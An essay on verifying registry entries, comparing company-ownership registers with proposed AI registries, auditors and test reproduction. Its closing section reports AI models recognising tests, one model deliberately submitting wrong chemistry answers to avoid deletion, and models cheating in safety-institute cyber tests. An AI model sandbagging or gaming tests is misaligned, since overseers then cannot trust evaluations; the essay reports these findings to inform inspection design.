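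Jersey is not an EU member, but after promising in 2019 to open its register, it cited the EU case as a reason to wait. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) reports that journalists still have to rely on leaks and UK filings to find out who owns a Jersey company. Jersey plans to consider their requests one at a time and has not ruled out letting owners find out who asked about them, which might deter a reporter investigating the London flat from asking.

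Access to one entry at a time also limits what researchers can discover. Global Witness could count hundreds of thousands of companies without a declared owner because it had the whole register. A researcher who must name a company before seeing its entry can check a suspicion about that company but can't search the register for suspicious patterns. The Court of Justice of the European Union has made bulk access harder to defend. In September 2026 it ruled against a Latvian law that published the personal details of every shareholder in public limited companies, partly because unidentified users could download the data in bulk (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, 2026).

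### Secrecy in AI registries

The privacy reasoning in these rulings applies much less strongly to an AI registry. An entry for the Lyon software mostly describes a company and its product, and does not show how much money anyone has.

Companies and agencies would rely on commercial and security secrecy instead. Guha and colleagues note that disclosure could expose trade secrets or help people manipulate a system. Social media platforms have long argued that if they explained how they moderate content, users would learn how to evade moderation. This concern is reasonable for detailed technical information. It seems weaker for a one-line statement that software ranks job applicants, since the provider presumably advertises this to employers.

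The case for unchecked entries is much weaker when the entries are secret. Outsiders can't correct the police and migration entries in the EU database, because they can't read them. The same would apply to the confidential registry of large models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed. Officials have to do the checking of secret entries that the public would otherwise do.

Unlike AI registries, ownership registers are also read by banks and some other businesses, which have to identify their customers' owners for themselves. Under EU rules that apply from July 2027, a bank that finds an error in the register must ask the customer to correct it, within 14 days at most (Transparency International EU, *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership*, 2026). Nobody has a similar duty to check a hiring tool's entry, and the employer who buys the tool benefits if a false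 exemption goes uncorrected.

### False assurance

So far, an unverified entry has looked better than nothing. It can be worse if readers trust it too much.

Guha and colleagues argue that AI inventories and similar disclosures "may fail if they cannot be verified". They compare these disclosures to American food labels. Regulators had cut back on random checks, and in 1994 government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. The labels looked official, but few shoppers could test whether they were accurate. Guha and colleagues see the same danger of false assurance in the federal AI inventory. It at first left out the facial recognition that US Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, because the agency had declined to classify it as AI. The agency added it after academics pointed out the omission.

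Guha and colleagues also think governments underestimate how much work verification takes. Many claims about an AI system can be checked only through an in-depth audit, which a regulator may lack the staff or the legal power to carry out. If too many systems have to register, officials are less likely to notice errors in any one of them.

Their own article includes evidence that disclosure can work without much enforcement. A study of hedge funds by Honigsberg, one of the co-authors, found benefits without stronger enforcement where the investors were sophisticated, although a study of accounting rules found benefits concentrated in places that had also strengthened enforcement. Investors with their own money at stake have good reason to question what a fund tells them. An applicant for a warehouse job has neither the information nor the bargaining power to do the same, so unchecked entries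 will probably protect her much less.

Complaint handling shows the harm from false assurance most clearly. In the registry of 1,000 systems, suppose a high-risk system is ten times as likely as a low-risk one to attract a complaint. If someone complains about a system declared low-risk, the chance that it is really high-risk rises from 3.2% to 25%. An authority that closes the complaint because the system is registered as low-risk ignores its best evidence that the entry is wrong, when it might have investigated if there had been no registry.

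Readers can therefore reasonably use the entry to decide where to look first, but it gives them little reason to stop there. A notice that nobody has checked the entries, like the one on New York's inventory, may discourage readers from trusting them too much, but it doesn't help them tell which entries are false.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Ownership registers are an imperfect guide to AI registries, partly because a risk label is more open to dispute than an owner's name. Experts disagree about what counts as AI and how to measure its risks, so some of the 30 "false" entries in the example could be honest disagreements. Those would be harder to prosecute, and they would make the 30% figure less precise than it looks.

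An AI system can also change after its provider describes it. Guha and colleagues point out that further training, new instructions or a connection to other software can make a model much more capable. Share ownership changes too, but someone has to transfer the shares, whereas an employer can turn a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants by typing a paragraph of instructions, without the chatbot's provider knowing.

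People can rearrange their affairs to avoid either kind of register, but the results may differ greatly. If an owner splits her shares among relatives who do what she tells them, she still controls the company, but the register no longer shows the public her name. A provider that removes the ranking feature so that its software qualifies for an exemption may leave applicants better off. In that case the law has worked, even though the registry has one fewer high-risk entry.

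A more serious problem is that AI has no outside list equivalent to the land registry, since an employer can start using software without telling any public office. Researchers can build a list, but Guha and colleagues report that about thirty Stanford students needed more than a year to compile one of AI uses in US federal agencies. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 120,000 models when they wrote, but a list of available models doesn't show who is using them, or for what.

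The comparison with shell companies is too pessimistic for the largest AI developers. Few companies can train the most capable models, and regulators know who they are. An authority with modest resources could inspect all of them, so none could avoid inspection by filing a false entry. This advantage doesn't extend to the many firms that build products on those models. It may also shrink, because smaller models have matched some abilities of the leading ones in research that Guha and colleagues cite.

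Unlike a shell company, even a small provider needs customers. It can tell the registry that its software merely organises applications, but it has to tell recruiters about the ranking feature if it wants them to pay for it. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own hiring doesn't need to advertise it, so the tool could be as hard to find as the owner of the London flat was before 2022.

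## Identity checks, evidence checks and paid certifiers

Governments that decide to check register entries usually promise to "verify" them. Verification can mean four kinds of work, and a registrar can do one of them thoroughly and still leave many false entries in place.

### Four kinds of verification

A form check tests whether an entry is complete and possible. A computer can do this as the entry arrives, without any outside information about the company. An identity check confirms that the person named in the entry exists and is who they say they are, usually by comparing their face with their passport photo. A content check compares the entry with evidence that the filer does not control. A recheck repeats any of these checks later, since an entry that was true when filed may no longer be true.

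The table applies the first three to the London flat, assuming that whoever does the content check can get good evidence.

| Problem with the entry | Form check | Identity check | Content check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's birth year is 9988 | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The owner is an invented person | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The owner is a stranger whose name somebody stole | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
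| The owner is the shareholder's accountant, who agreed to the lie | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The company falsely says it has no owner | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The shareholder sold the company after filing | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only in a recheck after the sale |

If the Jersey company never registers, none of these checks will find it, because there is no entry to check.

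A form check costs almost nothing once the software exists, and an identity check works much the same way for everyone. But to find out who really owns the Jersey company, an official might need share records, bank statements and a trust deed, most of them held abroad. Governments understandably start with the cheaper checks.

The same is true of AI registries. A form check would reject an entry that gave no purpose for the Lyon software, and an identity check would confirm that its provider is a real firm, but neither would reveal that the software ranks applicants.

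### The UK starts checking identities

The UK has run the largest recent test of identity checks on an ownership register. For most of its history, Companies House had little power to question what companies filed, and its register has listed directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). A 2023 law gave the registrar new powers and objectives, one of which is to ensure that the register is accurate and "contains everything it ought to contain" (Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024)).

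Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025 for company directors and PSCs. New directors had to pass before taking up the role. People already on the register had staggered deadlines over the following year. Each person proves their identity on a government website or through an authorised agent, such as an accountant, and receives a personal code, which they attach to every role they hold. If the date of birth linked to the code differs from the one on the register, they cannot attach the code until somebody corrects the error.

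By 31 March 2026, Companies House had issued 3.81 million codes, and people had attached codes to 3.74 million appointments, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). An appointment is one role at one company, so someone who directs three companies has three appointments.

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Companies House sent 983,000 letters to companies whose directors or owners had missed a deadline, according to figures that Spotlight on Corruption obtained through a freedom of information request. That is nearly one letter for every five companies on the register. Spotlight on Corruption treats the letters as a sign of disarray, but they are weak evidence of dishonesty, because plenty of honest owners probably got one. A person who both directs and owns a company has to give the same code twice, through different services, and the second time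 must be within a particular 14-day window. One commenter on Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) listed four codes and passwords and had no idea which one to use.

The transition ended in November 2026. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies had complied and that people had verified more than 12 million appointments. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) gives more exact figures for 11 November, with 88.1% of companies compliant and another 11.4% "on a route towards compliance or enforcement", which means they hadn't yet complied. If the register is still about as large as it was in March, when it had 5.5 million companies, the 11.4% is more than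 600,000 companies. Companies House aims to have every company either compliant or on such a route by the end of March 2027, a target it could meet with many people still unverified.

The 88.1% may also be a poor measure of verification among owners. It counts companies that have met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, the annual filing in which a company supplies its *directors'* codes. Owners supply theirs separately, so it seems that a company could count as compliant even if its owner had not verified. The clearest figure for owners is older and comes from Spotlight on Corruption, which reports that 183,000 PSCs were in default in May 2026.

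### What the checks have corrected

The checks have improved the register. By November 2026 they had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for PSCs.

The checks also seem to have prompted people to review their entries. In the week before the checks became compulsory, Companies House accepted 15,300 changes to PSC details, 62% more than in the same week of 2024. In the fortnight after, it accepted 18,200, an increase of 96%. Applications to close companies rose by 24% over the following months. Companies House suggests that people were reviewing and updating their details, which is the most natural explanation. But some of the changes could have replaced a made-up owner with a real person willing to lend their name, and the totals don't show how many did.

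Larger clean-up figures come mostly from other powers that Companies House received in March 2024. By the end of March 2026 it had removed 151,000 registered office addresses, 119,000 officer addresses and 95,200 PSC addresses. It had also taken 22,900 documents off the register and blacked out parts of 77,900 incorporation documents because they included a person's data without their consent.

These are real gains for the people concerned, some of whom had received debt demands for companies they had never heard of. But misused addresses are an unusually easy kind of false entry to find, because the victims have a reason to complain. Complaints to Companies House will not expose false entries made with the consent of the person named, such as an accountant who agrees to pose as the owner of a flat.

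### A verified person who is not the owner

Suppose the PSC register names that accountant as the owner of a UK company that really belongs to his client. He has a valid passport and his face matches the photograph, so he passes the identity check. He attaches his code, and the word "Verified" appears beside his role even though the entry is false.

Companies House says its identity check is "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are" (Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025)). Its intelligence assessment lists the use of front directors, who hold the position in name while somebody else runs the company, among the common ways of abusing the register.

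The label could still mislead. One reader of the agency's blog, who checks customers for money laundering risks, asked whether a verified PSC could count as proof of identity for the company's owner or controller. The label is good evidence that the named person exists but no evidence that they own anything, and a busy bank employee could easily miss the difference.

Other owners avoid the identity check because their company names no person to check. The company can say it has no PSC, or it can name another company as its owner. Companies House confirmed in January 2026 that corporate owners faced no identity requirements. Spotlight on Corruption lists further gaps that had no timetable for closure as of June, including limited partnerships and companies that act as directors of other companies. If the reform makes it harder to invent an owner, people who want to stay hidden have more reason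 to use one of these routes.

Even the person who files the form may be unverified. In *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency*, King (2026), the agency's chief executive, expected checks on people who file documents to begin no earlier than November 2026.

Most people verify their identity only once, which is sensible because identities rarely change. Ownership does change, but the annual confirmation of who owns a company is still the company's own statement, so the reform rechecks very little of the information that goes out of date.

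Identity checks still help against front owners. The accountant could once appear as "J. Smith" at one company and "John Smyth" at another, but officials can now connect all his roles to one verified person. If he claims to own 300 companies, they can ask how he paid for them. Prosecutors will also know whom to charge, and some accountants will refuse to lend their names if the entries can be traced to them. These benefits depend on somebody asking how he paid, which is the start of a content check.

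Companies House has begun to do some of that. It can now compel a company to answer a formal query about its filings, and has tried this on companies that claimed to be dormant. For the ROE, it looks up companies in foreign registries before sending penalties. It has also rechecked the content of some entries on that register, which covers about 33,000 entities, and by March 2026 had added notes to 339 entries because it believed the entity no longer existed in its home jurisdiction. But the Insolvency Service's first convictions under the new rules, in September 2026, were for failing to verify an identity or letting an unverified colleague act as a director (Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026)). All three defendants received small fines, and nobody accused them of hiding an owner.

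### What a verification agent checks

The ROE has required professional verification from the start, and Companies House keeps that verification separate from the new identity checks. The professional verification sounds like a check on the content of entries, which the PSC register lacks.

Tax Policy Associates' *Douglas Barrowman* (2024) gives reasons for doubt. It examined companies connected with Barrowman, a businessman whose group provides tax and legal services, and concluded that 27 of them had unlawfully failed to disclose their ownership. About half were UK companies with entries on the PSC register, where no agent had to verify anything. One offshore company had apparently not registered. The rest were offshore companies on the ROE, and nearly all had used the same verification agent, FCLS.

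The simplest error was in the entry for Chester Ventures, which had paid £9.25 million for a townhouse in Belgravia. The entry named "Soldaldo PTC Limited" as an owner, with a company number one digit different from that of Soldaldo (PTC) Limited. Tax Policy Associates could find no company with the name and number in the filing. It thinks this was a typing mistake, and argues that even an automated search would have caught it. It infers from this and the other filings that FCLS was not really verifying anything, and it called for a prosecution.

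Tax Policy Associates' more serious allegation, that Barrowman himself should have been listed as an owner, is harder to establish from public records. The organisation expected that he had significant influence over Chester Ventures, but acknowledged that some of the other companies might belong to his group's clients. Chester Ventures amended its entry the same month. The analysis is one organisation's finding, not a court ruling, and does not include a response from Barrowman or FCLS.

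A reader who knew the regulations pointed out that agents only have to check the owners whom the client names, a limit that matters well beyond this case. Tax Policy Associates agreed and revised its text, but still maintained that anyone who gives the trustees instructions belongs on the register.

A conscientious agent could therefore approve an entry that hides the real owner of the London flat. The Jersey company names the accountant, the agent examines his documents, and nothing obliges the agent to ask who paid for the flat. Removing bad agents would solve only part of the problem, although this gap in agents' duties doesn't excuse a failure to notice that a company doesn't exist.

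### Who becomes a certifier

Clients also choose and pay their own agents, and a client with something to hide will prefer an agent who asks few questions. The law tries to counter this by making agents liable: one who delivers a false filing without a reasonable excuse can commit the same offence as the company. But according to Tax Policy Associates, this risk led the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, to caution its members against accepting the work. If careful lawyers refuse it because they might be punished for a mistake, the work will go to firms that are more confident or less careful. Liability could then make the average certifier worse, unless somebody catches the careless ones.

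The UK's identity checks rely on private professionals too. By the end of March 2026, authorised agents had verified 783,000 people, roughly a fifth of those with codes. Verifying through the government website is free, but one man told Companies House that he faced a £120 charge to verify for a dormant company. An identity check is much easier to supervise than a judgement about ownership, because it has a standard list of documents and a right answer. Even so, Companies House lists "complicit" authorised agents among the common forms of abuse.

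At the end of March, Companies House had suspended 74 authorised agents and another 56 had lost their status. Companies House's *List of ceased or suspended ACSPs* (2026), updated on 27 August, shows more than 250 that had lost it. The increase is probably not a purge, because the agency also removes agents who tell it that they no longer want to be registered, and it suspends agents while it investigates them or waits for more information (Companies House's *ACSP ceased and suspended* (2025)). The list does not include reasons, so readers cannot tell from it how many agents did bad work and how many retired. It also has at least one apparent error that a form check would have caught, a removal dated 17 December 2026, nearly four months after the update.

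The list also names each agent's supervisor. The many supervisors include the tax authority, several accountancy bodies and the Faculty Office of the Archbishop of Canterbury, which regulates notaries, so standards could easily vary. In August 2026 Companies House published its own test of whether an agent is "fit and proper". Companies House can consider how an agent has carried out verifications, and can suspend or remove an agent even if its supervisor has taken no action (Companies House's *Fit and proper criteria for Authorised Corporate Service Providers* (2026)). This seems a clear improvement, because the agency harmed by bad certificates can now stop accepting them.

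Two recent cases show what happens without that kind of control. Three connected firms helped register more than 11,000 UK companies for overseas clients without doing any money laundering checks, and had not registered with the tax authority that should have supervised them. More than half of those companies have since faced enforcement action. In the other case, five companies filed false accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million, and named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without the professionals' knowledge. A registrar who accepts certificates therefore needs to hear from the certifier directly, because otherwise a filer can invent a certificate.

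### The Slovak register

Slovakia has required more of its certifiers since 2017. Companies that want public contracts or subsidies above certain amounts must join a register of "public sector partners". They can join only through an authorised person, such as a lawyer, notary, auditor or bank, who must be independent of the company. The authorised person identifies the beneficial owners and signs a publicly available document explaining how they reached that conclusion.

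If an entry is false, a court can fine the company's managers, and the certifier may have to pay that fine unless they can show that they acted with professional care. Anyone with good reason to doubt an entry can ask the court to examine it, and the company then has to prove that the entry is true. Usually the accuser has the burden of proof, so in London they would have to prove that the accountant is not the owner.

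The register's most famous entry identified the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a large agriculture company, which he had put into trusts the year before. The UK's ROE, which opened in 2022, shows the public much less about trusts.

The certifier's liability may not be the only reason for this, because a company that depends on public money also has a strong incentive to keep its place on the register. An offshore company that already owns its flat and has no plans to sell has much less to lose. One prominent success does not show how many other entries are false, and there appears to be no published error rate from a random sample. The Slovak design has better incentives than the British one on paper, and it has worked at least once in a hard case.

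The published reasoning may be the part of the Slovak system most worth copying. A certifier there has to explain the evidence, for example by writing that they saw the trust deed and it gives a particular man the income. A journalist with a different version of the deed could contradict that, whereas an outsider can do little with a UK verification agent's confirmation that a check took place.

### Discrepancy reports from banks

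Certifiers see what the filer shows them, but a bank may know a company from its payments. Since 2020, EU rules have required banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties to tell the registrar when a customer's entry doesn't match what they know about its owners. The UK imposes a similar duty. If the Jersey company's bank has been taking instructions from the woman in Madrid while the register names her accountant, the bank should report the mismatch.

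Using banks is attractive because they already examine their customers for their own legal protection, so comparing their findings with the register costs little extra. They also deal with customers for years and may notice if a company is sold. A verification agent has no similar reason to check again once the job is finished.

There is little public evidence about how many false entries these reports correct, or how quickly registrars act on them, but three weaknesses are fairly clear. A report appears only when two records differ, so an owner who tells the bank and the register the same lie will not trigger one. Some banks will look up a customer on the register first and then ask the customer to confirm the entry, which means the bank's record is partly copied from the entry it is supposed to be checked against. And the company that owns the flat may have paid cash and have no UK bank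 to file a report.

A discrepancy report is also only a reason to investigate. The registrar still has to establish which account is right, and may well find that the bank's file was out of date.

### Who would certify an AI entry

An AI registry could require an independent auditor to certify each entry, or at least each claim that a system is exempt from the strict rules. New York City has a similar requirement for hiring software. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

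The law defines independence fairly strictly. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still picks and pays the auditor. The audit is also narrow. It compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities or gives them high scores, and doesn't establish whether the employer has other tools that it hasn't mentioned.

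*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked for the published results. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its recruiters have the final say, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers could not tell which, and they call this situation "null compliance".

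In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's office found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part or that someone should have audited it.

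New York's experience is only weak evidence about the quality of AI auditors, since most employers never published an audit, but it is much better evidence about who should decide whether an audit is necessary. If the provider of the Lyon software needs an audit only when it admits that the software ranks people, it can falsely deny this and avoid the auditor who would have exposed the false statement. An auditor would therefore need to examine the claim to an exemption too. The ROE has the same gap for companies that claim to have no owner.

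Current proposals for AI auditors mostly address how to do the work well. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a procedure for outsiders who assess an AI system. It includes interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, a rubric for scoring each stage of development, and a template for the final report. The researchers tried the procedure on a document-labelling tool at a large private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the procedure. They describe the results as early evidence that it is usable and finds real problems, but say larger and longer studies are needed.

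They deliberately call this assurance rather than auditing, a distinction borrowed from accounting. An audit in their sense examines what a finished system does and finds fault with it. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to help them improve it. That is probably the more useful service for a company that wants better software, but an adviser who works with the Lyon provider for a year, and hopes to return next year, would find it awkward to tell a regulator that the provider's registry entry is false.

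Kim and colleagues prefer outside assessors, who are less likely to have a conflict of interest, but note that outsiders may not get the data they need. They define an outsider as anybody external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That definition would keep the software's own engineers from assessing it, but it doesn't specify who chooses the assessor or who pays.

The best evidence on whether paid certifiers report accurately comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit whatever the true level was. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of the plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The regulator assigned the auditors,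 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

This experiment is a very direct test of whether the client should choose the certifier, but it changed several things together, so the repeat measurements may explain much of the result. Pollution is also easier to measure than whether software "materially" influences a recruiter. An honest auditor could still be wrong about the Lyon software, and a second auditor might disagree in good faith. Still, a registry could copy the arrangement without much difficulty by charging every provider a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Providers would reasonably object that an auditor chosen by the state would see their trade secrets, but confidentiality rules can deal with most of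 that.

Liability is harder to set. An AI auditor who risks nothing has little reason to look beyond the documents that the provider hands over. If auditors were liable for every error, cautious firms would turn the work down, as the Law Society advised solicitors to consider doing, because a provider can change its software the day after it is certified. The Slovak rule is a reasonable middle course, because certifiers can avoid liability by showing that they took proper care. For AI, the rule would need a clear record of what the auditor examined, including the exact version of the software and the model inside it. Without that record, if the tool turns out to rank applicants, the provider and the auditor could dispute whether it already did so when the auditor approved it.

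Buyers, insurers and model suppliers could report mismatches in AI registries, as banks do for ownership registers. The employer in Lyon benefits from a false exemption, so it can't be relied on to report it. An insurer that covers the employer against discrimination claims would lose money if the software turned out to be high-risk, so it has a reason to ask what the software does and compare the answer with the registry. The firm that trained the underlying language model may also have useful information, if the provider described its product as a ranking tool when it signed up. Neither the insurer nor the model supplier currently has a duty to report a mismatch, and the supplier might hesitate to inform on its own customers.

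## Which facts in an AI entry can be checked

Even an honest, well-paid auditor needs evidence. She could confirm the name of the Lyon software's provider in a few minutes, but finding out whether recruiters read the applications the software ranks lowest might take weeks, and she would need the employer's help.

A registry entry reduces an inspector's work by turning some open-ended questions into claims she can confirm or refute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) distinguishes verifying a claim from assessing a system. Confirming that a developer trained a model on one named dataset is verification, whereas working out what data the developer used is assessment.

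*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways to support verifiable claims about AI. Gillian Hadfield, one of its many co-authors, later proposed a national registry of large models. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues suggested that a registry could track models over time, but wrote that "it's not clear what information should be stored in such a registry" or how anyone could verify it. Newer proposals give more detail on what to store than on how to verify it.

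### Ten fields and the evidence for them

The table lists ten facts that a fairly complete entry would include, drawn partly from the EU's form and from proposals by McKernon and colleagues and by Scassa. The effort ratings in the fourth column are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Field | Outside evidence | Who holds it | What a check takes | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity | Company register, contracts | Company registrar, customers | Minutes at a desk | Who is liable if the system causes harm |
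| Market status | Invoices, tender notices, support contracts | Customers, procurement offices | A few letters | Whether customers still run a withdrawn version |
| Intended purpose | Brochures, manuals, training courses | Provider, customers | A day of reading | What customers do with the system |
| Actual use | Usage logs, staff instructions, interviews | Deployer | Several days, and the power to demand records | Uses that leave no trace in the logs |
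| Underlying model | Supplier's bills and access records, or the model file | Model supplier, hosting company | An hour if the supplier cooperates | Whether the supplier changed the model but kept its name |
| Training compute | Chip rental bills, electricity records, training logs | Cloud company, data centre | Weeks of specialist work on confidential records | What the chips were calculating |
| Test results | A new test on data the provider hasn't seen | Deployers with past cases, testing institutes | Days to months of expert work, and access to the system | Performance in conditions that nobody tested |
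| Safeguards | Settings, attempts to get around them | Deployer, hosting company | A few days of an engineer's time | Whether the safeguard stays on afterwards |
| Human oversight | Decision logs, staffing records, watching reviewers work | Deployer | Log analysis and a site visit | Whether reviewers feel free to disagree |
| Incidents | Complaints, appeals, lawsuits, insurance claims | Ombudsmen, courts, insurers | Days of matching records | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

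The rows near the top, which describe the company and its product, are the easiest to check. The lower rows matter more to a rejected applicant, and the deployer holds most of the evidence for them.

Even knowing who provides an AI agent, a system that takes actions without a person approving each one, may not settle who is legally responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The paper proposes a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person. Such a registry would still need to confirm that this person had accepted the responsibility.

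Vague wording can make an otherwise easy check impossible, because nobody can refute a claim that software "supports recruiters". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test, including who the system is for, what conditions it needs and which uses are excluded. An inspector could try to disprove an entry that said the software "does not score or rank applicants". Golpayegani and colleagues ran into a related problem when designing a machine-readable format for the EU database. They left out the description of how a system works, partly because there are no guidelines for writing one.

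Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It matters most if a registry uses it to decide which models have to register, because developers near the threshold then have a reason to understate it. A registry can roughly check the figure by multiplication. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the training run uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The registry can confirm the number of chips and days from the rental bill, and the speed from the manufacturer's published figures. But the 40% comes from the developer, and the bill doesn't show whether the chips were used to train the model or for something else, such as climate simulations.

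Reuel and colleagues describe a stricter method. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, along with a record of the training process. An inspector then uses neutral computers to check whether the recorded process would have produced the model. In 2024 this was still impractical for the largest models, partly because training involves randomness and partly because nobody had built a computing cluster that both sides would trust. The method also wouldn't reveal a second training run that the developer never mentioned.

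Incidents are hard to check because registries would first have to define them. Depending on the form's definition, California's employment department could truthfully have reported its pause on about 600,000 legitimate benefit claims as one incident, as 600,000, or, if only software malfunctions counted, as none.

### Updates and system identity

If the auditor tests the Lyon software in March and its provider switches to a different language model in April, her report will describe a version that is no longer in use.

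The EU AI Act treats an updated high-risk system as a new one if it has undergone a "substantial modification". Ferrario quotes the Act's definition, which covers changes made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan for in its original assessment. The change must also affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. After such a change, the provider has to assess the system again.

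The provider applies this test to its own product, and saves money if it decides that nothing substantial has changed. Ferrario warns that vague rules could encourage providers to exploit the ambiguity, and also thinks it unrealistic to expect providers to foresee every permissible change. Exempt systems never had an original assessment of this kind, so under the definition an inspector seems to have nothing to compare an update with.

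Ferrario's main example is an invented hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. Eleven other institutions in the country have licences for it. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce age bias and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree.

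Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if its function, which standards it has to meet, and how well it meets them all stay the same. The hospital system has probably become a new one by this test, because the provider changed the standards for fairness and explanation. Nobody has tried the test on real providers.

Taken literally, it would make almost every update a new system, because performance always shifts a little. Ferrario therefore suggests combining the measures into one score and dividing that score into bands, so that only a move into a different band would prompt a new assessment. But a gain in accuracy could then hide a fall in fairness. Ferrario would make providers declare and justify how they weight each measure, and argues that tracking the measures separately would set off too many alarms. That worry is reasonable when each alarm means an expensive reassessment,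 but in a registry an alarm might only mean adding a line to an entry, so separate bands for each measure seem practical.

A sensible registry would require a new entry if any of the following changed:

- the system's purpose, or the kind of people it is used on
- the underlying model, even if the supplier kept the same product name
- what the system can do without a person's approval
- a test result, if it moved outside the range that the provider had declared

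Smaller changes, such as a fix to the display, would need only a dated line in a change log.

The Act has no equivalent rule for deciding whether two hiring tools on sale at the same time are the same system. One firm might sell its ranking software to five resellers, each of which gives it a new name and a slightly different screen. The registry would then show five apparently unrelated products. If an inspector found that one of them rejected older applicants, she would have no easy way to learn that the other four probably did too. Ferrario's checklist for comparing systems includes version numbers, test methods and change logs, most of which are not required in the EU entry.

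Inspectors also need to detect changes that nobody reports. If the software runs on the employer's computers, inspectors can use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character produces a different hash. An inspector can compare the hash of the installed software with the one in the entry in about a minute. A mismatch shows that somebody changed the file, but the change might be anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a new ranking method.

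This doesn't work if the software runs on the provider's servers and the inspector sees only its answers. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible solution that uses enclaves, which are secure areas of computer chips. The developer loads the complete system into a group of enclaves, and an auditor examines it there. The enclaves then produce a certificate of exactly what she examined, which goes into a public registry. Anyone who later uses the system can request a certificate with each answer and check whether it matches the one in the registry.

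In 2024 this was too slow for all but a few critical systems, and developers might update their systems faster than auditors could re-examine them. Speed is probably much less of a problem for a small scoring tool than for a large language model, because a small tool can run on an ordinary processor, and many of those already had enclaves. But researchers had found numerous potential vulnerabilities in enclaves.

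### Reproducing test results

An inspector can try to reproduce a test result by repeating the provider's test on the same data, which would expose an arithmetic mistake or an invented number. She can also test the system on new data, which is much more informative because it shows whether the result holds for examples the provider didn't choose.

Anyone checking an entry needs access to the model. Many developers don't release their models, so outsiders can only send in questions and read the answers. Reuel and colleagues cite researchers who argue that such tests can "produce misleading results" because they reveal too little about what causes a flaw. Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access, including the risk of theft. The checker also needs the right version, but companies often update their commercial models and replace old ones without notice, so a true result reported in March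 could be impossible to reproduce in May.

New test data matters because developers may train their models on existing tests, even by accident. Many standard tests for language models are on public websites, and developers collect training data from the web, so a model can do well because it has already seen the answers. An inspector can avoid this problem by writing her own questions and keeping them private.

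A newer difficulty is that language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that an agent had inferred it was in a test environment, partly from its knowledge of the institute's work, and might therefore behave differently in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the institute's testing Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores on a chemistry test. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set.

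A score can also be too high because the model cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its detection program may have missed some cheating. A provider could declare a score in good faith without knowing that the model had earned part of it by cheating.

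In 2025 AISI found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in a more realistic test environment, which it had built to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. An inspector testing the Lyon software could go further and slip invented applications into the employer's normal intake, so that nothing marked them as a test.

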